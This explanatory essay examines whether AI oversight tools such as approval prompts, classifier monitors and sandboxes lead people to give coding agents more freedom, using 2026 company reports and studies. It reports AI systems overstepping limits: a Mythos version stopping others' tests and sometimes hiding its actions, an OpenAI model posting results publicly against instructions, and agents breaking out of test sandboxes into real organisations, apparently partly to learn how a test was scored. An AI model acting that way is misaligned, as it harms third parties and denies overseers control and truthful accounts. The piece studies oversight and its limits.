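Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for the user's approval before running a command or changing a file. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users approved 93 per cent of these requests, and many eventually stopped paying close attention. Users tired of the prompts could turn them off or set up a sandbox, which took some work. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the approval rate at 97 per cent and reports that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts off. Nearly half of active command-line users had written rules that approved some commands automatically, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything.

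Most commands are harmless, so even a perfect reviewer would approve most of them, and a high approval rate does not prove that people are careless. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, who thought they were in a general coding study. One prompt in each session showed a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if approved. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. The testers may have been less careful than usual because none of their own code was at risk. The later rate may also be lower because the testers who reached 50 prompts were the ones who clicked through quickly.

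Auto mode replaces most of the prompts with a classifier, a second AI model that compares each potentially risky command with what the user asked for and blocks those that go too far beyond that request. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. The classifier blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands in the experiment. In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default on several subscription plans, partly so that Claude Code could work unattended for longer. At businesses that adopted auto mode, people using it submitted about 25 per cent more pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program.

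These figures give a rough estimate of the offset share if dangerous commands arise at a constant rate per pull request. Of every 100 dangerous commands, 86.4 would get through at the testers' level of attention, and 11.0 would get past the classifier. With 25 per cent more work, the 100 commands would become 125, and 13.8 would get past the classifier. The reduction would then be 84 per cent instead of 87, an offset share of about 0.04. Work would have to grow nearly eightfold to cancel the whole gain.

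The estimate is much less favourable for a careful user. Someone who reads every prompt and catches 95 per cent of dangerous commands lets through 5 in 100, so switching to auto mode would more than double the number that get through, even if the amount of work stayed the same. When Anthropic's engineers introduced the feature, they reported that the classifier had missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions. They called the classifier a substantial improvement for people who had turned off the prompts, but "arguably a regression" for those who carefully checked every action. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent.

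Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. An AI model graded how much harm the agent had done and whether the user had asked for it. Seriously harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 per cent of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. But Anthropic does not say how many sessions there were in each mode, how long they lasted or what share of them it flagged. If auto mode had about 2.6 times as many flagged sessions, the number containing serious harm would have been the same in both. Users also chose their own mode, so they may have given the agent different kinds of work in each.

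### Trust grows with experience

People also give coding agents more freedom as they get used to them, even without a new oversight tool. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports on a study of millions of interactions that Anthropic published in February 2026. The figures here come from a summary on a personal wiki, jc-aiwiki. New users let Claude Code approve all its own actions in about 20 per cent of sessions, while people with at least 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest stretches of uninterrupted work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45, but the median stretch stayed at about 45 seconds.

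Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for beginners. They seem to have moved from approving each step to intervening when something looked wrong. That may be a better use of their attention. But a turn without approval prompts can include many more actions, so they may have checked a smaller share of what the agent did, even though they interrupted more often.

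*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the study's text as reposted by The Greek Courier, describes "a steady accumulation of trust". It also notes that the default setting required manual approval, so part of the change may just be people adjusting the product to suit them. People who complete 750 sessions are also unusually keen users and may have been more trusting from the start. If they trusted the agent because it had worked well, rather than because a safety measure protected them, this was not offsetting behaviour.

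Exposure is growing quickly in any case. Anthropic's economic researchers report that the share of projects on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, that show signs of coding-agent activity has more than doubled since late 2025. Only the growth that auto mode caused counts against it, as with coal output after the safety lamp.

### The mountain guide

In April 2026 Anthropic published a report on the abilities and risks of a new model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic called it the best aligned model it had released, meaning the one that most reliably behaved as Anthropic intended, but said it probably also posed the greatest alignment-related risk. To explain how both could be true, Anthropic compared the model to a seasoned mountaineering guide. Such a guide may be more careful than a novice, but clients hire him for harder climbs and he can take them to more remote and dangerous places,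 so they can be in more danger with him than with the novice.

Anthropic gave three reasons why the comparison fits. A more capable model can do more harm when it acts badly. It often solves problems in ways that users find hard to follow, so they learn less from a quick check. And because it usually works well, people have an incentive to give it more autonomy and watch it less. Only the last reason is offsetting behaviour, since the other two would add risk even if people used the new model as they had used the old one.

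Anthropic's staff behaved as the comparison predicts. Because the model had been reliable in testing and early use, they used it widely, often giving it more access and checking on it less often than they had with earlier models. The company then recorded a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with earlier versions of the model. In one, a researcher asked the model to stop one test, and it also stopped similar tests that other people were running. In rare cases it tried to hide what it had done. Anthropic admitted that it had not known how risky these versions were when it first let staff use them, partly because its automated tests were poor at reproducing long sessions on networked computers.

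Whether total harm rises or falls depends on figures that Anthropic has not published. In an invented example, a new model acts recklessly in 4 of every million tasks, compared with 10 for the old model. If staff give the new model two million tasks instead of one million, the expected number of incidents still falls from 10 to 8. But if each incident also does twice as much harm, total harm rises by 60 per cent (8 × 2 = 16, compared with 10).

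Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) put the overall risk at "very low, but higher than for previous models", even though the company's monitoring had improved. If that is right, better alignment and monitoring together did not fully offset greater capability and freer use. However, the assessment is a judgement based on many kinds of evidence, and it does not separate the effects of freer use and greater capability. The Transformer news article *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* draws the more cautious lesson that alignment does not necessarily create safety.

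Results from later models did not settle the question. In June, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 did slightly worse than Mythos Preview on behaviour tests and still sometimes acted recklessly. In September, it reported certain unwanted actions by Mythos 5.1 in fewer than 0.01 per cent of the responses it monitored. At a rate just below that, nearly 10,000 of every 100 million responses would include such actions.

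### OpenAI's pause and its new monitor

OpenAI provides the clearest case of a company restoring an AI system's freedom because it had added a monitor. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 20 July 2026) describes an internal model that can work on a problem for very long periods without help and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. Earlier models usually stopped and went back to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often looked for a way around it. In one test it posted its results on a public website, despite instructions to post them only on an internal channel. OpenAI's existing tests had not predicted this behaviour, and the company paused access to the model.

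Many of OpenAI's controls checked each action separately, so they could miss a series of steps that looked acceptable individually but led to something nobody would have approved. The new monitor follows the whole sequence. It can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether the model should continue. OpenAI also wrote new tests based on the incidents and trained the model to remember its instructions better during long tasks.

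OpenAI tested the safeguards by replaying "a small set" of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more bad actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed low severity. It then restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious attempts to get around the safeguards.

Restoring access with the monitor in place added some risk compared with the pause, when the model could do no harm inside the company. The risk was probably still lower than before the pause, as long as staff did not give the model much longer or more sensitive tasks. OpenAI does not say whether they did, how many cases it replayed, what share the monitor caught or how often users dismissed its warnings. The replays also used situations that OpenAI had already studied, so the safeguards may work less well against unfamiliar behaviour. OpenAI has since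 adjusted the monitor to interrupt people less often, which it says has not weakened the protection.

### Tests that reached real systems

Sandboxes let researchers give a model tasks that would be too dangerous on an open network, such as breaking into a practice computer. Researchers can also switch off some of the model's usual safeguards to see what it could do without them. In 2026, some sandboxes turned out to be less isolated than companies had believed.

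In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, found that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the test was scored. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that three Anthropic models breached three real organisations in tests that the company had set up incorrectly. In a less serious incident, Mythos 5.1 read files outside its test environment while an external partner was evaluating it.

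Neither company would knowingly have set its models to attack real organisations, so they ran these tests only because they trusted the sandboxes. The incidents therefore resulted partly from relying on an oversight tool. The tests also had a safety purpose, since a developer that finds a dangerous ability early can add protection before releasing the model. Nobody can calculate an offset share, because neither company has said how many similar tests ran safely or which tests it would have dropped if it had doubted the isolation.

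The organisations that the models attacked had not chosen to take the risk. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield point out in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) that such incidents involved unreleased models, so rules that apply only at release would not have covered them.

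### More code than people can read

Programmers usually review each other's proposed changes, called pull requests, before adding them to a program. AI has made it much easier to write code than to review it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their output within a year. By April 2026 the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025.

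Over the same period, the total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times and the number of reviewers 1.5 times. The company closed the gap mostly with AI reviewers, whose coverage rose from about 19 to 84 per cent of pull requests. The share that humans reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent. The table combines these shares with the growth in volume, with early 2025 set to 100.

| Pull requests | Before | April 2026 |
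|---|---|---|
| A human reviewed and commented | 39 | 65 |
| A human approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human reviewed | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

People therefore commented on about two-thirds more pull requests than before, but the number that no human reviewed grew ninefold.

The usual measures of quality barely changed. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91 to 85 per cent, and the share that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. But the number of reverts grew. He and colleagues estimate that by April 2026 AI use had multiplied each developer's reverts by 1.4 and total pull requests by 1.8. These estimates imply that AI use lowered the rate of reverts by about 22 per cent (1.4 ÷ 1.8 = 0.78).

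He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but not as proof that quality held up. Reverts and merges do not capture hidden bugs, service failures or code that will be hard to maintain. People also have to notice a fault before they can undo it, and they are less likely to notice when fewer of them read the code. But AI reviewers may have caught as many faults as people used to. To find out, researchers would need to compare these developers with a similar group who produced as much code without AI reviewers.

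AI reviewers are also unlikely to have caused most of the extra output, which came from using AI to write code. Without the reviewers, the company would have had to accept longer delays or merge more code that nobody had checked. But late in the study, the company began approving some pull requests automatically after an AI review, which is a clearer case of an oversight tool replacing human attention.

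Other evidence is mixed on whether people scrutinise AI-written code less. Pull requests that the same company had labelled as AI-written received about 9 per cent more human comments than the same author's other work and took about 20 per cent longer from first human review to merging. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of five coding agents received more comments than those written by people, although agents' work was merged faster on average. In *On Autopilot?* (2026), however, most of the open-source pull requests that people had written with AI were closed without an explicit review.

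Bodkin and colleagues examined open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, human comments per thousand lines of code fell by 64 per cent for pull requests with signs of AI use and by 54 per cent for others. Over the same period, the amount of code submitted by the median regular contributor rose by 183 per cent. If total code grew by as much, reviewers wrote at least as many comments as before (2.83 × 0.36 = 1.02), but spread them over nearly three times as much code. Reviewers were probably working at least as much as before, but they could no longer keep up. Open-source projects may differ from AI companies, though Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher who said that he barely looked at raw code any more.

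### Lessons from earlier disasters

Most of these studies and company reports measure a single part of a system, such as the share of commands a classifier blocks. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* that good scores for the parts do not make the whole system safe. Safety, they say, also depends on staff, deadlines, incentives and how an organisation passes on warnings. The title refers to AUC, a common measure of how well a model sorts cases into categories, and to *Unsafe at Any Speed*, Ralph Nader's 1965 book on car safety.

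They draw lessons from earlier disasters. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, people in several teams knew about the weakness that destroyed it, but the organisation did not act. Overconfidence in the design of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, led operators and regulators to discount early accidents. When Boeing added a new subsystem to the 737 MAX-8, it told regulators that the subsystem had worked well in a military aircraft, although the new version differed in important ways. OpenAI likewise found that its existing tests did not predict how a long-running model would behave.

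Kroll and colleagues also warn against multiplying small failure probabilities and trusting the result. For example, two monitors that each miss 10 per cent of dangerous actions will together miss only 1 per cent if their mistakes are unrelated, but could still miss 10 per cent if they have the same blind spots. A company that gave its agents more freedom because of the lower figure could be underestimating the share of missed actions by a factor of ten.

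The paper's examples are disasters, so they cannot show how often a better component made a system safer. The paper also does not measure whether today's AI developers take more risks because of their oversight tools. But it gives a good reason not to treat a classifier's 89 per cent success rate as an 89 per cent reduction in harm.

### When tests lead to restraint

Oversight can also lead companies to give AI systems less freedom. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. According to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026), the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. Anthropic had also offered Mythos Preview only to a limited group of customers.

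Both companies also interrupted work after incidents. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in some training that summer. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company stopped external hacking tests and suspended its riskier training for several weeks. In September, OpenAI announced another pause in training its most capable models. *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that the company would resume only when confident that it had additional safeguards.

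These cases show that better oversight does not always lead to more risk. They are weaker evidence that restraint outweighs offsetting behaviour, because companies announce their pauses but rarely disclose when they saw a warning and carried on. The same kind of tool can also have both effects. At OpenAI, monitoring helped reveal a problem that led to a pause, and a better monitor then helped justify ending the pause.

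Bodkin and colleagues want stricter conditions for continuing. They argue that people should oversee AI systems that help build new AI until a developer has a strong safety case for doing without that oversight. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. They propose "comprehension audits" in the meantime, in which independent auditors choose a piece of research and question the staff responsible for it at short notice. The staff must answer without AI help. If they cannot explain the work, the company would have to stop developing it and suspend any release that depends on it until they can.

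The auditors could check a random sample of projects rather than all of them. If staff failed to understand a quarter of their projects, 17 audits would have a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one failure (1 − 0.75¹⁷). If they failed to understand 5 per cent, the same chance would require 90 audits. Bodkin and colleagues also expect the audits to make staff more careful, and cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked automated advice more thoroughly.

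OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies, but neither has agreed to let them test whether staff understand the work. No AI company has yet tried a comprehension audit. In the first trial that Bodkin and colleagues propose, a company that failed the audit would not be obliged to stop.
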